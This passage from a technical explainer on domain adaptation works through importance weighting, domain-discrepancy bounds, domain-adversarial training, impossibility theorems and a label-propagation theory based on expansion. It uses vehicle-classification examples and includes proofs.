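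Capping the weights reduces the noise but gives too little weight to inputs that are rare in the source. Zhang and colleagues combine a cap with a second model. They use half the data to fit a function $\hat f$ that predicts the quantity of interest at each input, average $\hat f$ over the target inputs, and then add the weighted average of its errors on the other half. Suppose that $\hat f$ predicts an error rate of 10% for every vehicle in the example. The true rates are 2% for cars and 30% for motorcycles, so the correction is $0.5\times0.2\times(-8)+0.5\times1.8\times20=17.2$ points. Adding this to 10% again gives 27.2%, even though $\hat f$ was wrong. If $\hat f$ had been right, its errors would have averaged zero for each type of vehicle, and wrong weights would not have biased the estimate. The estimate converges to the truth if either the weights or $\hat f$ does, a property that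 Zhang and colleagues call double robustness.

Weighting is not always necessary. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that in kernel regression, a flexible method that a later section covers, the unweighted estimator still converges when $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ is finite, though not at the best possible rate.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

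The developer rarely knows $p_S(x)$ or $p_T(x)$, and estimating two densities in many dimensions is hard. A classifier can estimate their ratio directly. The developer mixes equal numbers of source and target inputs, marks each with its origin, and trains a classifier to predict the probability $c(x)$ that an input came from the target. By Bayes' rule, the ideal answer is

$$c(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

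The mixture contains 45 target motorcycles for every 25 source motorcycles. Without using class labels, the classifier should therefore give a motorcycle a 64% probability of coming from the target, which corresponds to the correct weight of 45/25 = 1.8.

The formula magnifies small errors when $c(x)$ is close to 1. A probability of 99% gives a weight of 99, and 99.5% gives 199. A difference of half a percentage point would hardly affect the classifier's accuracy, but it doubles the example's weight. Zhang and colleagues add a cap partly because estimated ratios are unstable when little is known about the two distributions.

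High-dimensional inputs make extreme probabilities more likely. With the Gaussian shift of 0.5 in one coordinate, the best possible classifier identifies the origin of 60% of inputs, and this rises to 94% with the same shift in 40 coordinates. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that high-dimensional features often contain information that separates the domains but is irrelevant to the label. The make of a hospital's scanner is a plausible example. A classifier that recognises the scanner can separate the two hospitals perfectly, so every source weight falls to zero, even if both hospitals have the same kinds of patients.

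### A bound for inputs the source does not cover

Cai and colleagues say that the source rarely covers the target's support in practice. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does not need this. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers under consideration, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of classifier $h$ on the source and target. Every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

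$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

- **Source error**, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, which the developer can estimate from labelled source data.
- **Discrepancy**, $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)$. Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. This term is the largest difference between those shares over all pairs.
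- **Joint error**, $\lambda$, the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)$ that any single classifier in $H$ achieves. It is small only if one classifier works well on both.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the smallest joint error. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By definition, their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most the discrepancy. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these terms gives the bound, with $\lambda=\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$.

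In the vehicle example, let $H$ contain the eight classifiers that assign each of cars, motorcycles and people to one of the two classes. The correct classifier is in $H$, so $\lambda=0$. Motorcycles rise from 25% to 45% of images, which makes the discrepancy 20 points. A classifier that labels all motorcycles as people has a source error of 25%, and its target error equals the bound of 45%. A classifier that labels all cars as people has the same source error and the same bound, but its target error is only 5%. The bound is the same because it must hold even when all of a classifier's mistakes fall on groups that become more common.

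A classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs gives a rough estimate of the discrepancy without labels. If its error rates on source and target inputs are $a$ and $b$, the estimated distance is $2(1-a-b)$, which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation. The estimate tends to be too low because finding the best separating classifier is computationally intractable and the bound uses a richer set of classifiers, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the discrepancy is small.

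Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon reviews, using a linear classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The target was clothing reviews, and the sources were reviews of other products. Target error was higher for more distant sources, as the theory predicts. But the numerical bound was useless, because for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. The full theorem also has a term for sampling error. With their 1,600 word features, 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain and 95% confidence, this term is about 9.7, though no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million unlabelled reviews from each domain.

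The joint error is a more serious problem, because measuring it requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues ignored it for the reviews, reasoning that words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. This assumption is reasonable for reviews, but it comes from knowledge of the task, and unlabelled data cannot confirm it.

### Training features that hide the domain

The bound led to a family of training methods designed to reduce its first two terms together. The best known is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. One part of the network, $g$, turns each input into features, and a second part predicts the label from these features. A third part, the discriminator, is trained to predict from the features whether the input came from the source or the target, while $g$ is trained to make this prediction less accurate. $g$ and the label predictor are also trained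 to predict the labels of source examples accurately. If the discriminator can do no better than guess, the features have roughly the same distribution in both domains.

Other methods of this kind, called distribution matching, measure the distance between the feature distributions without a discriminator. All of them discard differences that separate the domains, such as the make of the scanner, and are meant to keep those that matter for the label. Cai and colleagues note encouraging results when the style changes, for example from colour to grey-scale photographs.

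These methods leave out the joint error $\lambda$. That would be harmless if the features were fixed, because $\lambda$ would be constant, but training changes the features and therefore $\lambda$.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which this makes the method fail. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 below. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 above. A classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere is always right in both domains, so $\lambda=0$.

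Now let the feature be $x+1$ for source inputs and $x-1$ for target inputs. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can separate them. However, the source inputs with label 1 are now above 0.5, while the target inputs with label 1 are below it. For instance, −0.7 and 1.3 both become 0.3, though the first has label 0 and the second label 1. Whatever a classifier predicts for a feature value, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

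$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T=1.$$

A classifier with no errors on the source is wrong on every target input. The bound still holds, but the transformation has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees only that the target error is at most 100%.

Using $2-x$ as the feature for target inputs would have worked. It also makes them uniform between 0 and 1, but puts those with label 1 above 0.5, where the source has them. Both features match the distributions perfectly and allow zero source error, so the training objective has the same value for both. Li and colleagues prove a general version: if the source and target do not overlap, any wrong pairing of the labels can result from some perfect match of the features. In practice, the network's design and starting point make some matches more likely than others, which may be why the methods often work.

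### When class or subgroup shares change

Matching the feature distributions perfectly makes errors unavoidable when the class shares differ between domains. Li and colleagues show this with their label-shift example, where vehicles make up 50% of source images and 70% of target images. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier must predict "vehicle" equally often in both. A classifier with perfect source accuracy therefore predicts "vehicle" for only 50% of target images, so it must get at least 20% of target images wrong.

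Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of this type on $\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T$ for any method that matches features. The bound is half the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of distance between distributions) between the class shares. For the shares above, it is about 1.5%, so the direct argument gives a much stronger bound. They also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of handwritten or photographed digits. Target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The fall fits the theory, since the digits occur in different proportions in the three collections, but ordinary overfitting could also contribute.

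A more direct test changes only the class shares. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) reports one on VisDA, where a network trained on computer-generated images must classify real ones. With the full source data, DANN raised accuracy from 48.4% to 61.9%. When the source contained only 30% of the images from half of its classes, DANN raised accuracy only from 49.0% to 52.9%. A version of DANN that reweights the source classes reached 60.2% on the same reduced data.

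Reweighting classes cannot fix subpopulation shift, where the class shares stay the same. In the vehicle example, surplus motorcycles make up 20% of the target images. Giving them the features of cars matches the source and target feature distributions perfectly and causes no errors, since both are vehicles. But if the network's features for motorcycles are closer to those for people than to those for cars, the surplus motorcycles may get the features of people instead. Another 20% of the images, all of people, must then take on the features of cars to keep the distributions equal. The target error would be 40%, even with no errors on the source.

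Li and colleagues tested this on DomainNet, a collection of images of the same kinds of objects in styles such as photographs, sketches and clip art. They merged similar classes into broader ones and made some subgroups much rarer than others in the target. In a separate test, they made some classes much rarer than others. The table shows average target accuracy in per cent, with their results on VisDA for comparison. DANN, DAN, JAN and CDAN all match distributions. Self-ensembling and InstaPBM, Li and colleagues' own method, instead encourage the network to give the same answer for altered copies of an image.

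| | VisDA | DomainNet, class shares changed | DomainNet, subgroup shares changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.4 | 45.4 | 56.0 |
| DANN | 57.4 | 43.9 | 55.1 |
| DAN | 62.8 | 40.2 | 51.1 |
| JAN | 65.7 | 42.2 | 53.2 |
| CDAN | – | 45.6 | 52.4 |
| Self-ensembling | 84.3 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| InstaPBM | 91.1 | 53.2 | 63.3 |

All eight matching methods tested did worse than no adaptation when subgroup shares changed. One of them, which scored only 54.2%, relaxes the match by letting the target density exceed the source density by a limited factor. A factor of 1.8 would be enough to permit the harmless match in the vehicle example, but it would also permit harmful ones.

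The losses were modest, less than one point for DANN. The style of the images also changed in these tests, and Li and colleagues give no DomainNet results with the original subgroup shares. The table therefore shows that matching does not help under this combination of shifts, but not how much of the failure comes from the subgroups. Subgroup shares also shift outside artificial benchmarks. *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* grouped similar images within each class and found that the shares of these groups differ considerably between parts of the world.

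### What no algorithm can do

The failures above are failures of particular methods, and a better method might avoid them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied what any algorithm could achieve with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small discrepancy, and a small joint error. By the bound above, ordinary training on the source works when the discrepancy and the joint error are both small. They proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of these two conditions.

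Suppose many evenly spaced points lie on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points. The classifiers in $H$ are thresholds, which predict 1 below some value and 0 above it. Because the source and target points alternate, any interval contains nearly the same share of each, so spacing the points closely enough makes the discrepancy as small as we like.

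There are two possible worlds, one where every target point has label 1 and one where every target point has label 0. Covariate shift holds in both, because no point belongs to both source and target. The algorithm receives exactly the same data in both, so it cannot behave differently. Any classifier it returns has target errors that add up to 100% across the two worlds, so its error is at least 50% in one of them. More data would not help. $H$ contains a perfect classifier for the target in each world, so the choice of $H$ does not cause this failure. The worlds differ in their joint error, which is close to 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

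The other theorem shows that covariate shift and a small joint error are not enough without a small discrepancy. Its proof builds on a pair of examples that also show a weakness of reweighting. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which is wrong on 10% of source inputs and labels the whole target 0. Reweighting gives no weight to source examples below 0.9. The remaining examples all have label 1, so it labels the whole target 1.

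If covariate shift holds, reweighting is always right on the target and ordinary training is always wrong. If the target labels are 0 instead, the reverse is true. The available data are the same in both cases, so a developer choosing between the two methods has to guess whether covariate shift holds. For the theorem, Ben-David and colleagues place source and target points alternately between 0.9 and 1, so that covariate shift holds whichever labels the target has. Even an algorithm that assumes covariate shift therefore cannot tell the two cases apart.

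Importance weighting works under covariate shift despite these theorems, but the amount of data it needs depends on how much the source and target overlap. Suppose only one source example in a million came from the region where the target's points lie. Those examples would have a weight of a million, $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ would be at least a million, and a million source examples would be worth at most about one from the target. The method eventually works as the sample grows, but no fixed sample size is enough for every such problem. Ben-David and colleagues add that in realistic problems the same input almost never appears twice, so nearly any labels are consistent with covariate shift.

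A single labelled target example would show which of the two worlds is real. With more labels, the source data may become unnecessary. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues calculated that, with the review task's 1,600 features and a typical distance between domains, ignoring the source data entirely minimises their bound once the developer has about 3,130 labelled target examples.

Without target labels, the developer needs an assumption that connects the labels of inputs the source covers to the labels of inputs it does not. Under covariate shift, one rule labels all inputs, but the labels it gives can change from any point to the next. Limiting the density ratio removes the problem by requiring overlap. Linear regression instead assumes that the same coefficients apply everywhere, so labels in one region constrain the predictions in all others. A third option is to assume that similar inputs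 tend to share a label, in which case the zeros on the odd points would carry over to the even ones. Cai and colleagues make this assumption and add a condition, called expansion, that lets labels spread through a whole subpopulation.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* also says a domain expert should be able to judge whether an assumption holds. An assumption about the joint error is hard to judge, since few experts could say how well the best linear classifier would do on two sets of images. A radiologist can more easily say whether a slightly brighter scan would still show the same disease.

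## How can labels spread from known subpopulations to unseen ones?

Suppose that small changes to a photograph of a vehicle, such as cropping or brightening it, never turn it into a photograph of a person. A labelled photograph then provides evidence about the labels of unlabelled photographs that closely resemble it, and those provide evidence about the photographs that resemble them. Label propagation uses such chains to carry labels from the source to the target. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting classifier has a small error on the target, including on subpopulations that never appear in the source.

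### Pairs of subpopulations and a teacher

The theory divides the source inputs into subpopulations $S_1,\dots,S_m$ and the target inputs into $T_1,\dots,T_m$. All inputs in $S_i$ and $T_i$ share the true label $y_i$, and different pairs never overlap. $S_i$ and $T_i$ can look quite different, like the poodles and labradors above. The pairs appear only in the analysis, so the developer does not need to know what they are or how many exist.

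In every source subpopulation, the teacher classifier $g_{tc}$ must give the right label more often than any other single label, by a margin $\gamma>0$:

$$a_i(y_i)-\max_{k\ne y_i}a_i(k)\;\ge\;\gamma.$$

Here $a_i(k)$ is the share of $S_i$ that the teacher labels $k$. With two classes, a margin of 0.5 means the teacher is right on at least 75% of each source subpopulation. With 30 classes, a teacher that is right on only 32% still has a margin of about 0.3 if it spreads its mistakes evenly over the other 29 labels. No such condition applies to the target.

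The mass ratio $r$ limits how much a subpopulation's share can grow, so that $\mathbb P_T(T_i)\le r\,\mathbb P_S(S_i)$ for every $i$. In the vehicle example, the motorcycle share grows the most, from 25% to 45% of all images, so $r=45/25=1.8$. A limit on the density ratio would be much stricter, because it applies to every input. If all the source motorcycles were photographed by day and all the target motorcycles at night, the source would not cover the target and reweighting would fail, but $r$ would still be 1.8.

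### Neighbours and expansion

For each input $x$, the developer chooses a set $\mathcal B(x)$ of altered copies that should have the same label. It usually contains everything within a small distance of some standard alteration of $x$, such as a crop. The distance may be between pixels or between features from a network. A classifier's consistency error is the share of inputs whose label changes somewhere in this set:

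$$R_{\mathcal B}(g)=\mathbb P_{x\sim U}\big[\exists\,x'\in\mathcal B(x):\ g(x')\neq g(x)\big],\qquad U=\tfrac12(S+T).$$

Here $U$ is an equal mixture of source and target. The theory assumes that the true labelling $g^*$ has a consistency error below a small number $\mu$. This rules out the worse of the two worlds in the impossibility proof above, where odd points have label 0 and even points have label 1. In that world, the true labelling has a consistency error of 100% if altered copies reach the next point on the line.

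Two inputs from the same pair are neighbours if they share an altered copy, that is, if $\mathcal B(x)$ and $\mathcal B(x')$ overlap. The neighbourhood $\mathcal N(A)$ of a set $A$ contains all neighbours of its members, including the members themselves. For labels to spread through a pair, no part of the pair can be cut off from the rest. Expansion makes this precise. Let $U_i$ be the mixture $U$ restricted to pair $i$. Multiplicative expansion with factor $c>1$ means that every subset $A$ of every pair with $U_i(A)\le\frac12$ satisfies

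$$U_i(\mathcal N(A))\;\ge\;\min\big(c\,U_i(A),\,1\big).$$

With $c=1.5$, a set containing 20% of a pair must have a neighbourhood containing at least 30% of the pair. The paper defines expansion with equal weight on $S_i$ and $T_i$ within each pair, but its proof uses $U_i$, which weights them by their actual shares. Under $U_i$, the source counts for 25/70 of the motorcycle pair instead of half.

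*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) defines expansion for whole classes and shows that a Gaussian distribution expands. (Cai's group built on an earlier version of the paper.) Suppose each of the Gaussian's $d$ coordinates has variance $1/d$ and $\mathcal B(x)$ is a ball of radius $1/(2\sqrt d)$. Two inputs are then neighbours if they are at most $1/\sqrt d$ apart, which is one standard deviation in any given direction. Among all sets with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the smallest neighbourhood. Moving its boundary out by one standard deviation raises a probability of 50% to 84%, and 10% to 39%. The probability of any set up to one half therefore grows by a factor of at least 1.5, and small sets grow by the largest factors.

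### The algorithm

Among the classifiers in a class $G$, the algorithm picks the one that agrees with the teacher most often on the source, subject to a limit on its consistency error:

$$g=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathbb P_{x\sim S}[g(x)\ne g_{tc}(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_{\mathcal B}(g)\le\mu.$$

Consistency alone cannot find the right labels, because a classifier that calls everything a vehicle is perfectly consistent. Training only for agreement with the teacher would reproduce the teacher, including its mistakes.

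In the vehicle example, suppose the teacher is right on 75% of cars, 75% of motorcycles and 75% of people in the source, and $\mu$ is so small that the classifier has to give almost all of each connected pair a single label. That leaves essentially eight classifiers, one for each way to assign the two labels to the three pairs. The true labelling disagrees with the teacher on 25% of source images. Labelling all motorcycles as people would raise the disagreement on motorcycles from 25% to 75%, and the total to 37.5%. The true labelling has lower disagreement than any of the other seven classifiers. It also labels the target motorcycles correctly, because they belong to the same pair as the source motorcycles, and the calculation doesn't use the teacher's answers on them.

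### The bound on target error

Under these assumptions, the target error $\varepsilon_T(g)$ of the classifier that the algorithm returns satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(g)\;\le\;\max\!\Big(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\,3\Big)\,\frac{8r\mu}{\gamma}.$$

The bound depends on the teacher only through its margin, not its error rate. If $\mu$ is close to zero, so is the target error, even if the teacher makes many mistakes. The classifier can also have a lower error than the teacher on the source. The proof below also works with the source in place of the target, so setting $r=1$ gives a bound on the source error.

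For the vehicle example, let $r=1.8$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $c=1.5$. The first factor is $2.5/0.5=5$ and the second is $8\times1.8\,\mu/0.5=28.8\mu$, so the bound is $144\mu$. If the true labelling is inconsistent on fewer than one image in a thousand, we can set $\mu=0.001$, and the target error is at most 14.4%. At $\mu=0.01$ the bound is 144%, which guarantees nothing, and it falls below 100% only when $\mu$ is below about 0.007. On the source, the bound at $\mu=0.001$ is 8%, compared with the teacher's 25%.

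Expansion beyond a factor of 2 does not lower the bound, since $(c+1)/(c-1)$ is already 3 at $c=2$. The bound becomes very large when $c$ is close to 1, which is likely when few inputs lie between the source and target sides of a pair. The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as the sides move apart, when both are Gaussians of the kind above with equal shares, still with $r=1.8$ and $\gamma=0.5$. Half of the pair lies on the source side of the midpoint between the centres, and the growth of that half limits $c$.

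| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Largest possible $c$ | Smallest possible bound | $\mu$ at which this bound reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | $113\mu$ | 0.88% |
| 2 | 1.48 | $150\mu$ | 0.67% |
| 4 | 1.16 | $395\mu$ | 0.25% |
| 6 | 1.02 | about $2{,}560\mu$ | 0.04% |

Larger sets of altered copies would connect the two sides better. They would also reach more inputs from other classes, which raises $\mu$. (A third unlabelled dataset that fills the gap is another option, which the next section covers.)

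### Why the bound holds

The proof first shows that the classifier gives almost all of each pair the same label, then uses the teacher to show that this label is usually right.

Let $g$ be the classifier the algorithm returns. An input is robust if $g$ gives the same label to all of its altered copies. Non-robust inputs have probability at most $\mu$ under $U$. In each pair, the majority label is the one $g$ gives to the largest share of robust inputs. The minority set $\widetilde M$ contains every input whose label from $g$ differs from its pair's majority label.

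**The minority is small.** Let $A$ be the robust part of the minority set, and suppose for now that $A$ makes up at most half of each pair. Any neighbour $x$ of a point $x'$ in $A$ shares an altered copy $z$ with $x'$. If $x$ is robust, then $g(x)=g(z)=g(x')$, so $x$ has the same minority label and is also in $A$. Every neighbour outside $A$ is therefore not robust, and inputs that are not robust have total probability at most $\mu$.

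Expansion, however, requires $A$ to have many neighbours outside it. If $A$ has a share $p\le\frac12$ of a pair, its neighbourhood adds at least $(c-1)p$ or fills the whole pair, in which case it adds $1-p\ge p$. Summing over the pairs gives

$$\min(c-1,\,1)\;U(A)\;\le\;\mu,\qquad\text{so}\qquad U(A)\le\max\!\Big(\frac1{c-1},\,1\Big)\mu.$$

With three or more classes, the minority labels together may cover more than half of a pair, for example when the labels have shares of 40%, 30% and 30%. They can always be split into two groups that each cover at most half. To see why, assign the labels to the groups one at a time. If a label $k$ fitted into neither group, the two groups plus twice the share of $k$ would exceed 100%. The majority label has at least the share of $k$, so the two groups, $k$ and the majority label would also exceed 100%, which is impossible. The argument above applies to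 each group separately. This doubles the limit, and adding the inputs that are not robust gives

$$U(\widetilde M)\;\le\;2\max\!\Big(\frac1{c-1},\,1\Big)\mu+\mu\;=\;\max\!\Big(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\,3\Big)\mu\;=:\;C.$$

With $c=1.5$ and $\mu=0.001$, $C$ is 0.5%. So far nothing prevents $g$ from giving almost every motorcycle the same wrong label.

**Few subpopulations disagree with the teacher by much.** For source subpopulation $S_i$, let $s_i$ be its share of the source, $e_i$ the teacher's error rate on it, $d_i$ the rate at which $g$ disagrees with the teacher, and $m_i$ the share of $S_i$ in the minority set. These satisfy

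$$d_i+m_i\ge e_i.$$

This is because $y_i$ is the teacher's most common label on $S_i$, so the teacher differs from $g$'s majority label at least as often as it differs from $y_i$. Wherever the teacher differs from $g$'s majority label, $g$ differs from the teacher or from its own majority label.

Call a subpopulation discordant if $d_i>e_i+\gamma/2$. The true labelling meets the consistency limit and belongs to $G$, so the algorithm could have chosen it. The classifier it did choose therefore disagrees with the teacher no more often than the truth does: $\sum_i s_id_i\le\sum_i s_ie_i$. Discordant subpopulations exceed $e_i$ by more than $\gamma/2$, and the others can fall short of it by at most $m_i$. To balance,

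$$\frac\gamma2\sum_{\text{discordant}}s_i\;\le\;\sum_{\text{others}}s_im_i\;\le\;\mathbb P_S(\widetilde M)\;\le\;2C.$$

The last step holds because the source is half of the mixture $U$. Discordant subpopulations thus make up at most $4C/\gamma$ of the source.

The target error is small, at most $4rC/\gamma$, even if every target input in a discordant pair counts as a mistake. This bound holds because shares grow by at most a factor of $r$.

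In any other pair, the majority label is either right or wrong. If it is right, the only mistakes are on target inputs in the minority set, with probability at most $2U(\widetilde M_i)$, where $\widetilde M_i$ is the part of the minority set in pair $i$. If it is wrong, the margin comes in. The teacher gives the majority label at least $\gamma$ less often than the right one, so it departs from the majority label on at least $e_i+\gamma$ of $S_i$. But $g$ disagrees with the teacher on at most $e_i+\gamma/2$ of $S_i$, which means that $g$ itself must depart from its majority label on at least $\gamma/2$ of it. A pair with a wrong majority label therefore has a large minority, and its share of the target is at most

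$$r\,s_i\;\le\;\frac{2r}\gamma\,s_im_i\;\le\;\frac{4r}\gamma\,U(\widetilde M_i).$$

This bound also holds for pairs whose majority label is correct, because $r \ge 1$ and $\gamma \le 1$. Summing over all non-discordant pairs adds another $4rC/\gamma$, for a total of $8rC/\gamma$. Substituting the value of $C$ gives the theorem.

### How loose the bound is

With only two classes, the minority never covers more than half of a pair, so the proof doesn't need to split the minority. This lowers the factor of 5 in the vehicle example to 3, and the bound at $\mu=0.001$ from 14.4% to 8.6%.

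The bound improves much more if we use the fact that no subpopulation in the example is small. Keep $C=5\mu=0.5\%$. Discordant subpopulations then make up at most $4C/\gamma=4\%$ of the source. Cars, motorcycles and people each make up at least 25%, so none of them is discordant. If one of them had a wrong majority label, at least a quarter of it would be in the minority set, which is at least 6.25% of the source. But the minority set contains at most $2C=1\%$ of the source. All three majority labels are therefore right, and the target error is at most $2C=1\%$. The same argument gives a bound of $10\mu$ for any $\mu$ below 0.625%. At $\mu=0.6\%$, this bound is 6%, compared with 86% from the general theorem.

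The general bound is higher because Cai and colleagues set no minimum size for a subpopulation, and the algorithm may mislabel a small one completely. Suppose the teacher is wrong on a patch of inputs that makes up 1% of the source, and right on 75% of a small subpopulation that makes up another 1.9%. Let $G$ contain only two classifiers: the truth, and one that copies the teacher on the patch but gives the whole small subpopulation the wrong label. Copying the patch removes 1 point of disagreement with the teacher. Mislabelling the small subpopulation adds only 0.95 points, because disagreement there rises from 25% to 75%. If the patch has few enough inputs near its edge to stay within the consistency limit, the algorithm chooses the wrong classifier. With $r=1.8$, the mislabelled subpopulation can make up 3.4% of the target.

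With a smaller margin, the same patch could outweigh a larger subpopulation, so the bound has $\gamma$ in the denominator. A richer class $G$ would probably avoid the problem, since it could include a classifier that copies the patch and also labels the small subpopulation correctly. But the theorem has to hold for every class that contains the true classifier.

### Constant expansion and its error floor

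Multiplicative expansion applies to sets of any size, however small, so a single isolated cluster of unusual images is enough to violate it. Cai and colleagues also use a second condition that ignores small sets. Under $(q,\xi)$-constant expansion, every set $A$ with $U(A)\ge q$ that covers at most half of each pair must satisfy

$$U(\mathcal N(A))\;\ge\;U(A)+\min\big(\xi,\,U(A)\big).$$

The theorem takes $\xi=\mu$. If the robust minority (or either group, when the proof splits it) were larger than both $q$ and $\mu$, it would need neighbours outside it with a probability of at least $\mu$. Such neighbours are never robust, so a classifier with a consistency error below $\mu$ has too few of them. Each group is therefore no larger than $\max(q,\mu)$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged:

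$$\varepsilon_T(g)\;\le\;\frac{8r}\gamma\big(2\max(q,\mu)+\mu\big).$$

Theorem 2.2 in the paper states this bound with an extra factor of $\mu$, but the lemmas behind it do not produce that factor, and the paper's finite-sample theorem does not have it. The extra factor would make the bound go to zero with $\mu$, but without it the bound never falls below $16rq/\gamma$. In the vehicle example this minimum is $57.6q$, or 35% for $q=0.6\%$.

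An example confirms that the printed formula is wrong. Suppose 1% of target images show motorcycles under covers, and these images resemble each other but nothing else in the data. They make up 0.5% of the mixture, so the condition can hold with $q=0.6\%$ if everything else is well connected. A classifier can label all of these images "person" without any inconsistency. It also loses no agreement with the teacher, because the source has no such images. Its target error is at least 1%, however small $\mu$ is, but for $\mu=0.0001$ the printed formula gives a limit of about 0.004%.

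Wei and colleagues show that multiplicative expansion implies constant expansion with $q=\mu/(c-1)$. Multiplicative expansion therefore avoids the floor, because $q$ shrinks along with $\mu$.

### Teachers that must be right on the target

Wei and colleagues had already proved a bound that applies to domain adaptation, but it needs a better teacher. They use the teacher's predictions on the target as provisional labels, called pseudolabels, and train a new classifier to fit them while staying consistent on altered copies. Their theorem requires the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of every class in the target, and an expansion factor above 3 for sets up to the size of its mistakes. The new classifier's error is then at most

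$$\frac2{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(g_{tc})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu,$$

where $\mathrm{Err}(g_{tc})$ is the teacher's error on the target and $c$ is the expansion factor or one divided by the teacher's highest error rate on any class, whichever is smaller. The first coefficient is below 1 only if $c$ exceeds 3, so the requirement ensures that the new classifier improves on the teacher when $\mu$ is small.

The earlier classifier, which mistakes 2% of cars and 30% of motorcycles for people, is wrong on 27.2% of target vehicles. This makes it just accurate enough to serve as the teacher. If it is right about people and the data expand strongly enough, $c$ is $1/0.272=3.7$, and the bound guarantees an error of at most about three quarters of the teacher's, plus $2.7\mu$. If the target motorcycles looked less familiar and the teacher mistook 40% of them for people, it would be wrong on 36.2% of target vehicles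 and the theorem would not apply. The bound from Cai and colleagues would not change, because it depends only on how the teacher performs on the source.

The two theories also differ in what has to expand. Wei and colleagues require each class to expand as a whole. The vehicle class would fail this requirement if the target's cars were a small set whose only neighbours were other cars, because that set would not grow. The other theory uses separate pairs for cars and motorcycles, so it does not require any connection between them.

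The older bound can still be lower. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of every class in the target and $c=6$. Wei and colleagues obtain this value in the Gaussian example, for sets of up to 16%, by tripling the radius of the neighbourhoods. Their bound is then $4\%+2.4\mu$, which is 6.4% at $\mu=1\%$. For $r=1.8$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the bound of Cai and colleagues is at least $86.4\mu$ however well the data expand, or 86% at the same $\mu$. It is lower only when $\mu$ is below about 0.05%. Its main advantage is that it applies to teachers that fail on the target, and such failure is the usual reason for adapting a model.

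The difference comes from the algorithms. Wei and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of disagreement with the teacher and inconsistency, so a classifier may copy some of the teacher's mistakes even though this makes it less consistent. A fixed limit on inconsistency allows much less of this copying. According to Cai and colleagues, Wei and colleagues refined their result in a later version by training repeatedly, but the refined result still needs a teacher that is mostly right on the target.

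Two recent papers on related problems keep the stronger expansion condition, with a factor above 3. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses it to argue that noisy pseudolabels can help with rare classes. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends the argument to cases where some mistakes count more than others.

### From whole distributions to finite samples

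The algorithm above uses exact probabilities under $S$ and $T$, but a developer has only a sample of, say, $n$ inputs from each. When inputs have many dimensions, hardly any of the sampled ones are neighbours. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates, two random inputs are about 1.4 apart, but neighbours must be within 0.01. A method that passed labels directly from one training example to the next would need a sample size exponential in the number of dimensions.

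The theory requires only the full distribution to expand. A neural network applies the same weights to every input, so if it is consistent around the sampled inputs by a comfortable margin, it should also be consistent around most unsampled inputs. To make this precise, Cai and colleagues use the all-layer margin, which Wei and Ma (2019) introduced in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*.

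The usual margin of a network is the gap between its score for the right label and its next highest score. For deep networks, the link between this gap and the error on new data is complicated, and some known bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers. The all-layer margin instead measures how much disturbance inside the network it takes to change the answer. If the layers compute $f_1,\dots,f_k$ in turn, add a disturbance $\delta_i$ at each one:

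$$h_1=f_1(x)+\delta_1\lVert x\rVert,\qquad h_i=f_i(h_{i-1})+\delta_i\lVert h_{i-1}\rVert.$$

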